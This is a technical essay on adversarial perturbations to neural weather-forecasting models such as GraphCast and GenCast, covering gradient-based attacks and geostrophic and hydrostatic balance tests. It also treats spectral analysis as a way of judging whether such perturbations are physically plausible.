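# Physical plausibility and spectral character of adversarial perturbations to weather models

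## Learned weather models, optimized perturbations and the meanings of "plausible"

An adversarial perturbation to a weather model is a change, usually small, to the atmospheric state the model starts from, computed to push the forecast toward a chosen wrong result, such as a hurricane missing a city or heavy rain where none is coming. Researchers have computed such perturbations for several learned weather models, which are neural networks that predict the weather from patterns in past data. The physical meaning of these perturbations is less clear. Some could be disturbances that the real atmosphere might well contain, in which case the altered forecast partly reflects how the real atmosphere behaves. Others could be fine-grained noise that resembles no weather system and that only the network responds to. Papers on the subject tend to use the term "physically plausible" when discussing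 this distinction, but they apply it to at least five different properties.

### What a learned weather model takes in and puts out

Weather services have long relied on physics-based models, which integrate the equations of atmospheric motion numerically on a supercomputer. A learned model replaces the equations with a function that has millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function, given the weather at one moment, returns something close to the weather a few hours later. The model learns whatever physics it respects from the data. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) point out in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* that nothing explicitly binds such a model to physical laws.

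One state of the atmosphere in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, consists of about 235 million numbers. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a latitude-longitude grid of 1,038,240 points, spaced 0.25° apart (about 28 km at the equator). Each point has five surface variables (temperature at 2 metres, two components of the wind at 10 metres, sea-level pressure and precipitation) and six more at each of 37 pressure levels (temperature, humidity, three components of the wind, and geopotential), or 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers in all. Each pressure level is a surface of constant pressure. The 500 hPa level, for instance, lies some 5.5 km up, and the geopotential gives its height at each point.

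GraphCast takes in two such states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and returns the state six hours ahead. For a longer forecast, the output goes back in as input. Forty passes make a ten-day forecast, in under a minute on a single chip. An attacker's change to the first input can grow over the forecast because its effects pass through the network again at every step.

GenCast, a later DeepMind model, differs in ways that affect how one attacks it. It moves in 12-hour steps, keeps 13 pressure levels and generates random forecasts (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). Each step begins with pure noise, which the network refines into one possible next state, so fifty runs from the same input give fifty different forecasts. Nvidia's FourCastNet is smaller, with 20 variables per grid point in the version that Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked in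 *Forecasting Fails*.

### Analyses and ERA5

A weather service estimates the 235 million values on a complete grid from readings that ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites take at scattered places and times. The result, called an analysis, is the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. To make one, the service takes a short forecast that it ran from the previous analysis and adjusts it toward the new observations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes this adjustment, known as data assimilation, as a compromise between staying close to the observations and staying close to the short forecast. The balance depends on how large the errors of each usually are. The error of the short forecast is called background error. Some of it always remains, so every analysis is a little wrong, and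 more so where observations are sparse.

ERA5 is a long series of analyses of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made with the version of its forecasting system that was in operation in 2016. Using a single version keeps the series uniform, though changes in the observing network still affect it. According to Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, the series runs hourly from 1940 to within five days of the present, on a grid of about 31 km with 137 levels. ECMWF also publishes the fields on the 37 pressure levels that GraphCast uses. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that work is under way on the first parts of ERA5's successor, which cover 2007 onwards.

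ECMWF estimated the uncertainty in ERA5 by running the assimilation as an ensemble of ten members at half the resolution. The analysis is uncertain where the members disagree. ERA5's lead author, Hans Hersbach, cautions in the Climate Data Guide that the members probably disagree too little, so the true errors tend to be larger than the ensemble spread.

ERA5 supplies both the inputs and the targets for training a learned weather model. GraphCast, for example, was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 to predict the next ERA5 state. A model's response to a pattern that never occurs in ERA5 is therefore never checked during training.

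### From a gradient to a perturbation

Training uses gradients. A computer runs the model, measures the error of the output, and works backward through the network to calculate how a slight change in each adjustable number would affect the error. An attack uses the same method, but holds the network fixed and calculates how a slight change in each *input* value would affect the forecast.

Write X for the input, f_T for the model applied T times, and δ for the perturbation. Let J be a target loss, a number that gets smaller as the forecast gets closer to what the attacker wants. The problem is then to find the δ that solves

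minimize J( f_T(X + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ and ε is the limit on it. The usual method starts at δ = 0, runs the forecast, computes the gradient of J with respect to every input value, moves δ a short way against the gradient, shrinks it if it has outgrown the limit, and repeats. When Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, ran an existing attack on GenCast as a baseline, 50 rounds of this took about 14 seconds per weather event.

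Published attacks define J and the limit on δ differently. J can be the average rainfall over a target region, which Ueyama and colleagues minimize, or the squared distance between the forecast and a made-up future state, as in the attack on FourCastNet. For the limit, Imgrund and colleagues require that δ average to zero for each variable and that its standard deviation stay under ε. The problem itself includes no physics, which can enter only through what the network has learned or through an added constraint.

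A small δ can noticeably change J because its effects add up across many input values. To first order, the change in J is the sum of g_i δ_i over all input values, where g_i is the gradient of J with respect to value i. Random noise has random signs, so most of that sum cancels, whereas an optimized δ gives every term the same sign. If all N gradients were equally large, an optimized perturbation would change J about √N times as much as noise of the same amplitude. For one GraphCast state, √N is around 15,000. Real gradients are uneven, so the true factor is lower, but an optimized δ still has a larger effect than noise.

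Arif and colleagues compare random noise with an optimized perturbation in FourCastNet. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 (in the model's normalized units) hardly changes the average forecast, while an optimized change to the 2-metre temperature alone, with 0.565 times the overall size of that noise, brings the forecast close to the false target. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the noise is spread over all 20 variables and the attack is concentrated in one, so a typical point in the temperature field moves by about 0.76 standard deviations. That is hard to call small, and calling a perturbation "small" means little without knowing what its size is averaged over.

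Meteorologists have good reasons to compute the gradient, because it shows which features of today's weather a forecast depends on. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, note the recent interest in using learned models to compute these sensitivities directly.

### Five things that "physically plausible" can mean

A paper that calls a perturbation realistic or plausible may have any of these in mind:

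1. It is small. Every value, or the typical value, changes by less than some limit. Imgrund and colleagues rest their claim that the changes look like natural noise largely on this.
2. It is smooth, or more generally correlated: neighbouring points, and successive times, change together. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, use "realisticness" for an altered input that keeps the spatial and temporal correlations of the original.
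3. It is balanced. Wind, pressure and temperature change together, in the proportions that the equations of motion impose on large-scale weather.
4. It resembles the errors that real analyses contain, in shape and location as well as in size.
5. It works in a physics-based model too. Start such a model from X + δ, and its forecast shifts in the same way.

These come apart easily, as a few invented cases show.

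A perturbation to the 500 hPa temperature over Europe could alternate like a checkerboard, adding 0.05 K at one grid point and subtracting 0.05 K at the next. This change is far smaller than the error of any thermometer on a balloon, but it has none of the other four properties. Neighbouring points change in opposite directions, no other variable responds, analysis errors do not alternate from point to point, and a physics-based model would smooth the pattern away before it could affect the weather.

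Suppose a perturbation warms the air by 1 K over a region 1,000 km across, from the ground to 500 hPa, fading out gently at the edges and changing nothing else. It is modest and smooth, but it violates hydrostatic balance. Warming a layer that deep should thicken it by about 20 metres and lift the 500 hPa surface with it, yet in the altered input the surface has not moved. Price and colleagues used similar perturbations to get more varied forecasts out of GraphCast. They added random fields that were smooth over about 1,200 km, drawn separately for each variable, with the same pattern at every level. They call the fields "quite crude" and say that they take no care to preserve physical invariants. The fields still improved GraphCast's forecasts at longer lead times, so a perturbation can be useful in a learned model without being physically consistent. With GenCast, all but the weakest fields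 made the forecasts worse.

A third, opposite case adds an entire Atlantic storm to the analysis, with a central pressure 30 hPa below its surroundings and matching winds and temperatures. The change is smooth and balanced, and a physics-based model would carry the storm along just as a learned one would. But the change is also enormous, and no modern analysis would wrongly include such a storm over a well-observed ocean.

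Many real errors are not smooth. People tend to imagine that they are, so resemblance to real errors is the property they most readily confuse with the others. Among ERA5's known flaws, the Climate Data Guide lists ship tracks in the sea surface temperature before 2007 and small jumps in the near-surface wind at 10 and 22 UTC, which come from the 12-hour assimilation windows. A δ that copied a ship track would be a thin warm line across the sea, realistic as an error but not smooth. Or suppose that δ is the difference between two members of the ERA5 ensemble, which is about as good an imitation of analysis error as one can get. If it turns GenCast's dry forecast for Valencia into a flood, while a physics-based model started from the same altered state keeps Valencia dry, then the flood is specific to the network even though the input is realistic.

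Finally, if a single column of air over the Gulf of Mexico is heated and moistened by an unrealistically large amount, both learned and physics-based models may well produce heavy rain there. The effect would then carry over to the physics-based model even though the perturbation is large, jagged, unbalanced and unlike any real error.

In practice, the properties are somewhat related. Ueyama and colleagues warn that unbalanced perturbations may decay quickly in a physics-based model. If so, balance would be useful but inconclusive evidence that an effect is physical. They leave the more rigorous test, running the perturbations in such a model, to future work and instead run them in GraphCast, a second learned model. This check is weaker because both models learned from ERA5 and could share errors.

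Which property matters depends on the aim. Someone who hopes to slip false data past a weather service needs δ to be small and to look like ordinary error, but doesn't need the other properties. According to Mahendran and colleagues, nobody has yet observed such attacks in operational systems. Someone who wants to steer the actual weather needs the effect to be physical. These aims can conflict. Arif and colleagues count it as a success that their attack changes the 2-metre temperature but leaves correlated variables such as wind and surface pressure untouched, because changing fewer fields makes the attack harder to detect. But a temperature change that leaves correlated variables untouched should raise doubts about whether it is physical.

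### The altered state and the alteration

"Plausible" can also describe either the altered state, X + δ, or the alteration, δ, and one can be plausible when the other is not. Replacing today's analysis with the one for the same date last year gives a plausible state, since the atmosphere was really in it, but the difference between the two is extremely implausible as an error in today's analysis. Conversely, removing half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air looks like an ordinary alteration, since an error of that size is unremarkable in the humid tropics, but over the polar ice, where each kilogram of air holds only 0.3 grams, it produces a state with negative humidity.

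For small perturbations, tests on X + δ are much the weaker kind, because the natural field swamps whatever is wrong with δ. Suppose that δ has a standard deviation of 0.07 in normalized units, the limit that Ueyama and colleagues took over from the original attack on GenCast. The natural field has a standard deviation of 1, so δ contributes about half a percent of the total variance. Let neighbouring points in the natural field have a correlation of 0.99, and let δ be the worst case, a checkerboard, whose neighbouring points have a correlation of −1. If the two fields are unrelated, neighbouring points in the sum have a correlation of

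(0.99 − 0.07²) / (1 + 0.07²) ≈ 0.98.

Anyone who compares 0.99 with 0.98 will conclude that the altered input is realistic, but the value for δ alone is −1, so the perturbation itself is clearly unrealistic.

Balance tests have the same problem, because real winds never balance the pressure field exactly. If the natural mismatch at some point is 2 metres per second, an entirely unbalanced δ of 0.3 metres per second is too small for the test to detect.

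Several published checks are of this weaker sort. The realism measures of Deng and colleagues subtract the autocorrelation of the original field from that of the altered field, which is the comparison of 0.99 with 0.98. The penalties in the attack by Arif and colleagues also act on whole fields. They penalize a field only when it exceeds its largest value during a five-day forecast or becomes rougher than its average over that time. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) compares adversarial values with the ranges that the same variables take in real data. A checkerboard of 0.05 K would pass this comparison almost anywhere on Earth. However, the paper also maps δ itself, variable by variable and in physical units.

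A test on X + δ can still detect some perturbations if it examines each spatial scale separately. Natural fields have very little variance near the grid spacing, so even a faint checkerboard may stand out there.

To test directly whether δ could pass as an analysis error, it is better to compare it with differences between members of ERA5's ensemble than with ordinary ERA5 fields, which are unsuitable because errors and weather differ in both size and shape. The ensemble differences are probably too small, so a δ somewhat larger than them could still be an ordinary error.

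## Geostrophic and hydrostatic balance as tests of a perturbation

Outside the tropics, the wind, pressure and temperature of the large-scale atmosphere constrain one another closely. Geostrophic balance gives most of the wind at 500 hPa from a map of that surface's height. Hydrostatic balance gives the mean temperature of the air between two pressure surfaces from their heights, usually to within a degree or so. Both equations are linear, or close to it, so they also hold for the difference between two balanced states. The residual from substituting a perturbation δ alone into the equations therefore measures how far it is from balance.

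### Geostrophic balance

Air accelerates from high pressure toward low. Because the Earth rotates, the Coriolis force also acts on moving air, at right angles to the motion (to the right in the northern hemisphere) and in proportion to the wind speed. Air that sets off toward a low therefore veers until it flows along the height contours, where the two forces can cancel. Leave friction and acceleration out of the equations of horizontal motion, and this cancellation is all that remains:

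f v_g = g ∂Z/∂x,  f u_g = −g ∂Z/∂y.

Here Z is the height of the pressure surface, x points east and y north, u_g and v_g are the eastward and northward components of the geostrophic wind, and g is gravitational acceleration. The Coriolis parameter f equals 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate and φ the latitude. At 45°, f is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) shows that in ERA5, the geostrophic wind at 500 hPa over the northern midlatitudes closely matches the actual wind.

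The residual of a perturbation is the wind that δ adds, minus the wind that its own height field calls for:

r_g = δv − δv_g, with δv_g computed from δZ.

A height wave of amplitude A and wavelength λ has a maximum slope of 2πA/λ, so the balanced wind peaks at 2πgA/(fλ). For an amplitude of 1 m at 45° latitude, that is about 0.2 m/s if the wavelength is 3,000 km and about 3 m/s if it is 200 km, because the shorter wave is steeper.

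Attacks that give every variable the same limit in normalized units can violate geostrophic balance. The attacks on GenCast, for instance, limit the perturbation δ to a standard deviation of 0.07. The 500 hPa height has a global standard deviation of roughly 300 m and each wind component one of roughly 12 m/s, so the limit is about 21 m for height and 0.8 m/s for wind. Those two amounts balance each other only at a wavelength of around 15,000 km. At 500 km, a wind of 0.8 m/s balances a height perturbation of 0.7 m, about a thirtieth of the limit. A δ that uses its full height allowance at the scale of ordinary weather systems therefore cannot be in balance.

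To compare perturbations of different sizes, one has to divide the residual by something. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which scores learned forecasts on several balances, takes the root-mean-square ageostrophic wind (the actual wind minus the geostrophic wind) and divides it by the root-mean-square wind. That works for whole states. It breaks down for a δ that changes the height and leaves the wind alone, because the denominator is then zero. A safer choice is

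ρ = ⟨|δv − δv_g|²⟩ / (⟨|δv|²⟩ + ⟨|δv_g|²⟩),

with angle brackets for an average over an area. This ratio is 0 for exact balance, 1 if the wind and height parts of δ are unrelated or if one of them is missing, and 2 if the wind blows exactly the wrong way round.

The result also depends on how the slope is computed. The usual centred difference subtracts the height at the next grid point to the west from the height at the next point to the east. These two heights are equal in a checkerboard, so the computed slope is zero, and a checkerboard in height with no wind is classed as balanced. One-sided differences detect the imbalance because they compare adjacent points.

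### Hydrostatic balance and the thermal wind

Hydrostatic balance concerns the vertical. The pressure at the bottom of a slab of air exceeds the pressure at the top by the weight of the slab, so dp = −(density) × g dz. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, turn this into a relation between variables that weather models carry. They first replace the density using the gas law, which gives p/(R T_v), where R is the gas constant for dry air. T_v is the virtual temperature, T(1 + 0.61q), which allows for humid air being slightly lighter (q is the specific humidity). Integrating from a lower level p₁ up to a higher level p₂ then gives

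Z₂ − Z₁ = (R/g) ln(p₁/p₂) × (mean T_v of the layer).

The thickness of a layer is thus proportional to its temperature. Between 850 and 500 hPa the factor is (287/9.81) × ln 1.7, or about 15.5 m per kelvin. Warm that layer by 1 K, and the 500 hPa surface must rise by 15.5 m relative to the 850 hPa surface. The residual of a perturbation is

r_h = δZ₂ − δZ₁ − (R/g) ln(p₁/p₂) × (mean δT_v of the layer),

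and dividing by the same factor expresses it in kelvin.

Humidity has little effect on either balance. An extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air raises the virtual temperature by about 0.17 K and the thickness of this layer by less than 3 m. A perturbation to humidity alone, which is an obvious way to attack a rain forecast, would therefore nearly pass both tests whether or not it was realistic.

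Joining the two balances ties temperature to wind. Subtract the geostrophic equation at the lower level from the one at the upper level, then replace the thickness with the temperature:

v_g(p₂) − v_g(p₁) = (R/f) ln(p₁/p₂) × ∂(mean T_v)/∂x.

The eastward wind obeys the same equation with −∂/∂y. Under this relation, called thermal wind balance, the wind changes with height wherever the temperature changes horizontally. At 45° latitude, a temperature wave with an amplitude of 1 K in the 850–500 hPa layer requires a wind difference between the two levels of up to 3 m/s if its wavelength is 3,000 km, and up to 46 m/s if its wavelength is 200 km. Strong fronts have wind differences that large, but a δ that scatters 1 K temperature noise at 200 km over a whole hemisphere would require them everywhere.

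Under geostrophic and hydrostatic balance, δZ at every level determines the perturbations to temperature and both wind components. Only one of these four variables is free at each point, so balanced perturbations form a subspace with roughly a quarter of the dimensions available to an attacker in those variables. Without a physical constraint, an optimizer stays in this subspace only if the network's gradient happens to keep it there.

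### Geostrophic adjustment

An unbalanced perturbation does not last in the real atmosphere. If a height anomaly has no wind around it, nothing opposes the pressure force, so the air starts to move. Part of the anomaly spreads away as gravity waves, while the Coriolis force turns the remaining motion into a balanced circulation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic adjustment, and a simple model gives the share of a perturbation that survives it.

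The model, known as shallow water, is a single layer of water of mean depth H on a rotating plane. Let h be a small change in the depth and ζ the vorticity, a measure of the local spin of the flow. The quantity ζ/f − h/H then stays constant at every point while the gravity waves come and go. Start with a height wave h₀ of wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) and no wind, which makes the constant −h₀/H. The flow ends up geostrophic, so that ζ = −(g/f)k²h. Substituting this gives

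−(gk²/f²)h − h/H = −h₀/H, and hence h = h₀ / (1 + k²L²), with L = √(gH)/f.

L is the deformation radius, roughly the distance that a gravity wave covers before rotation has had time to turn the flow. If the perturbation starts instead as a rotating wind over a flat surface, the same steps show that it keeps the fraction k²L²/(1 + k²L²) of its wind. With L = 1,000 km the fractions are:

| Wavelength | Height kept by a height-only perturbation | Wind kept by a rotating wind-only perturbation |
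|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 72% | 28% |
| 3,000 km | 19% | 81% |
| 500 km | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The rest leaves as gravity waves. Wind that converges or diverges without rotating has no vorticity and leaves the area entirely.

The height adjusts to the wind at short wavelengths, and the reverse happens at very long ones. An attack that puts 500 km ripples into the geopotential alone would have almost no lasting effect on the real atmosphere, but the same ripples in the rotational wind would mostly persist, even though both perturbations have ρ = 1. A large residual therefore suggests that δ is unlike natural disturbances, but whether δ is harmless also depends on which variable carries the imbalance.

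L also depends on vertical structure. A value of 1,000 km suits fairly deep disturbances, but gravity waves confined to a thin layer travel more slowly, which makes L smaller. With L = 200 km, a height-only perturbation 500 km long keeps 14% of its height, compared with 0.6% when L = 1,000 km.

Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, reproduces at least some of this behaviour. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started it from an average winter state, with a correction that kept this state steady. They then lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m over part of the North Pacific and changed nothing else. After one hour, a wind of about 5 m/s blew toward the low. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the height contours. Over the same period, the low weakened from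 100 m to 89 m after one hour, 74 m after three and 58 m after six. In the same experiment on the equator, the air flowed straight toward the centre and turned much more slowly, as it should where f is close to zero.

This is a severe test because the perturbation also breaks hydrostatic balance. If the 500 hPa surface drops by 100 m while the neighbouring surfaces stay fixed, balance requires the air between 600 and 500 hPa to cool by 19 K and the air between 500 and 400 hPa to warm by 15 K, but the perturbation changed neither temperature. No such imbalance occurs in ERA5, yet the model responded sensibly. The evidence is qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam did not run the same case in a physics-based model, and they used versions of Pangu-Weather that Huawei had trained separately for steps of one, three and six hours. Still, it means that an unbalanced δ can have a partly physical effect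 in a learned model, at least when δ is broad and smooth.

### Where the tests fail or need replacing

Near the equator, hydrostatic balance still holds, but the geostrophic formula divides by a number close to zero. At 10° latitude, a height wave with an amplitude of 1 m and a wavelength of 3,000 km implies a wind of 0.8 m/s, four times as much as at 45°. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes the band within 10° of the equator from its forecast tests, and *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) excludes everything within 20°.

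Near the ground, friction slows the wind and turns it toward low pressure, so the geostrophic test works best at levels well above the surface. Over mountains, the lowest pressure levels are underground, where ERA5 contains only extrapolated values. Neither test can detect a change to the 2-metre temperature alone, because that variable is not part of any layer between pressure levels.

Around a storm the air moves in a tight curve, and part of the pressure force goes into bending its path. Gradient wind balance accounts for this. For air circling a low at speed u and distance r from the centre,

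u²/r + fu = g ∂Z/∂r.

In a hurricane at 20° latitude, with a wind of 40 m/s at 50 km from the centre, the first term is 16 times the second. The geostrophic formula would turn the same height slope into a wind of 680 m/s. For a small perturbation the equation becomes

(2u/r + f) δu = g ∂δZ/∂r,

so the test depends on the storm that δ modifies. In this hurricane the bracket is 33 times f, and a change in the height field needs only a thirty-third of the wind that the geostrophic formula would demand. Anyone who tests an attack on a hurricane's track has to put the hurricane's own wind into the calculation.

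Even gradient wind balance is only approximate in a moving storm. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, examined storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. In the physics-based forecast, some winds above 40 m/s departed from the gradient wind by up to about 15 m/s. Much of the departure followed a pattern in which the storm's eastward motion added to the circulating wind south of the centre and opposed it to the north.

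Pasquini and colleagues tested geostrophic balance only where it should hold, at grid points with a Rossby number below 0.1. The Rossby number is the ratio of the acceleration that air undergoes as it moves through the wind field to the Coriolis acceleration. The same mask, computed from X, would also work for δ.

Convection causes a different problem. Thunderstorms break hydrostatic balance, but on scales that a 28 km grid barely resolves. Subramaniam and colleagues say the balance holds very closely at scales larger than about 20 km. The grid does resolve the air flowing into and out of rainy regions, and that flow is inherently ageostrophic. Bonavita points out that in midlatitude weather systems the ageostrophic wind accompanies rising air and precipitation. A realistic perturbation that brings on rain should therefore have some geostrophic residual, and requiring exact balance would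 exclude it.

### Natural differences as the standard

ERA5 does not satisfy the hydrostatic equation exactly. Subramaniam and colleagues computed its residual at ten random times in 2024 and found about 0.2 K at low levels when they used all 37 pressure levels. The residual was larger on the six levels of their own model, especially above 500 hPa. They had to tolerate some imbalance when they trained that model to respect hydrostatic balance. Their strictest tolerances, which they set from the median residual in ERA5, rise from about 0.2 K between 850 and 700 hPa to 1.9 K between 250 and 100 hPa.

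Much of this comes from the calculation rather than the weather, since averaging the temperatures at the top and bottom of a thick layer misses any curve in the profile between them. The formula that Pasquini and colleagues use introduces a similar error by replacing the logarithm of the pressure ratio with the pressure difference divided by the mean pressure. Between 500 and 400 hPa, this makes the expected thickness 0.4% too small, which for air at 250 K looks like an imbalance of 1 K. They did find a positive average deviation in this layer, of similar size in the learned forecast, the physics-based forecast and the analysis, and they name the coarse vertical levels as a possible cause.

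These errors largely cancel when one state is subtracted from another. For a δ of 1 K, the same formula is off by only 0.004 K. The residual of ERA5 is therefore too lenient a standard for δ, and a residual of zero is too strict, because real errors are not perfectly balanced. δ should again be compared with natural *differences*, either between members of the ERA5 ensemble or between an analysis and the short forecast that went into it (the analysis increment). If ensemble differences at 500 hPa had a ρ of, say, 0.3 and δ had a ρ of 0.95 at the same latitudes and scales, δ would not resemble analysis error, no matter how small δ was.

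The ERA5 ensemble and the increments are both too coarse to show what natural differences look like near GraphCast's grid scale. The increments are the coarser of the two, because ERA5's assimilation computes them on a grid of roughly 80 km. Assimilation systems also usually assume that background errors are largely balanced, so the increments are partly balanced by construction. At larger scales, it would be sensible to use both sources.

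The vertical test misses an alternating pattern, much as the horizontal test misses the checkerboard. If δ adds 1 K at one pressure level, subtracts 1 K at the next and so on upward, the average temperature change in every layer is zero. The perturbation therefore passes without any change in the heights of the pressure surfaces. Subramaniam and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to calculate temperatures from heights, one level at a time from the bottom up. In their formula, an error at one level reappears with the opposite sign at the next. Errors accumulated on the way up, so the team replaced this approach with a penalty during training.

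### Balance in the forecasts of learned models

Researchers have applied these diagnostics mostly to forecasts. In an early and influential study, Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based model over three days in September 2023. Pangu-Weather's geostrophic and ageostrophic winds were both too weak. The ageostrophic wind was too weak by a larger proportion, increasingly so at longer lead times. The physics-based model stayed close to ERA5 throughout. Vertical motion, which Bonavita inferred from the horizontal wind, was about 40% weaker in Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based forecast at ERA5's resolution.

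Pangu-Weather had become more balanced than the atmosphere, as measured by the plain geostrophic test. Bonavita rightly counts this as a defect, because the missing ageostrophic wind is the part that produces weather. A geostrophic residual can therefore be too small as well as too large, and the same would be true of the residual of δ.

Kasteleyn and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. They used archived ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020 from four learned models and from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. One of the learned models, NeuralGCM, combines neural networks with a solver for the equations of motion. For every forecast, they computed the root-mean-square residual of each balance and subtracted the ERA5 residual, so zero means the forecast is as imbalanced as ERA5. The hydrostatic test covers the layer between 850 and 500 hPa, where a residual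 of 152 m²/s² corresponds to 1 K.

| Model | Excess geostrophic residual at 12 hours (m/s) | At 5 days | At 10 days | Excess hydrostatic residual at 12 hours (m²/s²) | At 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.74 | −1.67 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.76 | −4.33 | −12.26 |
| GraphCast | −0.25 | 0.40 | 2.08 | −3.98 | −19.45 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −3.63 | −11.92 |
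| FuXi | 4.90 | 16.65 | 28.79 | −10.08 | −33.63 |

By day ten, FuXi's wind and height fields have almost completely lost geostrophic balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues judge that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather follow ERA5, which seems fair for GraphCast's first five days but slightly generous after that. The models' hydrostatic residuals are all lower than ERA5's, by 0.13 K for GraphCast at ten days, which Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute to smoothing. Across Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts, the geostrophic residual had almost no correlation with ordinary forecast error, so a model can be accurate without being well balanced.

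The positive numbers for Pangu-Weather appear to contradict Bonavita, who found too little ageostrophic wind in the same model. Differences in method could explain this. Kasteleyn and colleagues include latitudes between 10° and 20°, where a given bump in the height field produces a much larger geostrophic wind than at 45°, and they square the residuals, which gives extra weight to scattered large values. A forecast that is too smooth over most of the globe and slightly noisy in the height field could produce both results.

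*Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined storm Ciarán of November 2023 and found that the geopotential from several learned models was not smooth. The roughness was obvious in the geostrophic wind at 850 hPa, because that wind is calculated from the gradient of the geopotential, and taking a gradient amplifies short waves. Smoothing the fields removed the roughness. For the same storm, *FastNet* (2025) shows honeycomb patterns in the geostrophic wind of its baseline model. Adding the horizontal gradients of the fields to the training loss made the wind smoother.

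Pasquini and colleagues measured how much of the imbalance comes from noise in Bris, a Norwegian model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. They compared it with a physics-based model on the same grid. At 500 hPa, the median ageostrophic wind in Bris was well above that of the physics-based forecast and the analysis, and it grew with lead time. Replacing each value with the average over 13 × 13 grid points, a square about 32 km across, removed most of the difference, so the larger-scale flow was close to balance. Computing the residual of δ before and after smoothing would similarly show whether its imbalance is near the grid scale or in the broad pattern.

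ECMWF is examining its own learned model, AIFS. In the ongoing work *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) compute the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind at several pressure levels. They report systematic differences between learned and physics-based models, particularly in the more active parts of the midlatitudes.

The evidence for tropical cyclones is mixed. Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, compared storms in the learned models Pangu-Weather and Aurora with the same storms in ERA5. They used about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific, all outside the models' training periods, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. The simulated storms conformed to gradient wind balance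 less often than those in ERA5, and the departures were largest near the centre. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) reports that none of several versions of FourCastNet, each trained on a different selection of storms, satisfied the balance. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that, in typhoon Khanun, Pangu-Weather kept the relation between height and temperature but had limited ability to reproduce the relation between height and wind.

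*Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) concludes, by contrast, that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet keep the different fields of a tropical cyclone consistent, citing the warm core and the air converging at low levels. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a storm can have both features and still have the wrong wind for its pressure field. Gradient wind balance is therefore the stricter test. For storm Poly, however, Bris departed from the gradient wind by less than 5 m/s near the centre, much less than the physics-based forecast did. But the storm Bris predicted was too weak, and Pasquini and colleagues had first fitted a smooth surface to the heights, which filtered out the noise.

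All of these measurements are of a network's output, which training pulls toward the nearly balanced states in ERA5. An adversarial δ comes from the gradient with respect to the input, and ordinary training sets no target for that gradient. A model could therefore produce well-balanced forecasts and still be highly sensitive to unbalanced changes in its input.

No published study appears to have computed geostrophic or hydrostatic residuals on an adversarial δ. The attack papers set other conditions, none of which links one variable to another. For example, Arif and colleagues limit how many variables change and where, and *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* clips each change at three standard deviations. An attack that changes only the height, the wind or the temperature needs no computation, because its residual is the whole perturbation. For attacks that change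 all the variables together, the residuals could be any size. Computing them would take little work, since Imgrund and colleagues have released the code and artifacts of their attack on GenCast, and the calculation needs only δ in physical units and a set of ERA5 ensemble differences for comparison.

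## The size and the wavenumber spectrum of a perturbation

A spectrum shows how the variance of a single variable is divided among wavelengths, from the width of a continent down to the grid spacing. A broad warm patch and a checkerboard can both have a standard deviation of 0.1 K but very different spectra. The attack on GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues limits only the mean and standard deviation of δ. They base their claim that such perturbations are "statistically indistinguishable from natural noise" on a test of total variance, but whether the claim holds depends on the spectrum.

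### Spectra on the sphere

On a globe, patterns called spherical harmonics, written Y_n^m, take the place of sine waves. The total wavenumber n sets the scale of the pattern. The second index, m, runs from −n to n, and its magnitude is the number of waves around a circle of latitude. Setting m = 0 gives bands parallel to the equator, and m = n gives segments like those of an orange.

The link between n and wavelength comes from a property that *A scale-invariant formulation of the anticipated potential vorticity method* (2010) recalls: the harmonics are eigenfunctions of the Laplacian. Applying the Laplacian to Y_n^m returns the same pattern multiplied by −n(n+1)/a², where a is the Earth's radius. A sine wave of wavenumber k returns itself multiplied by −k². The harmonic therefore behaves like a wave with k = √(n(n+1))/a, and its wavelength is

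2πa / √(n(n+1)) ≈ 40,000 km / n.

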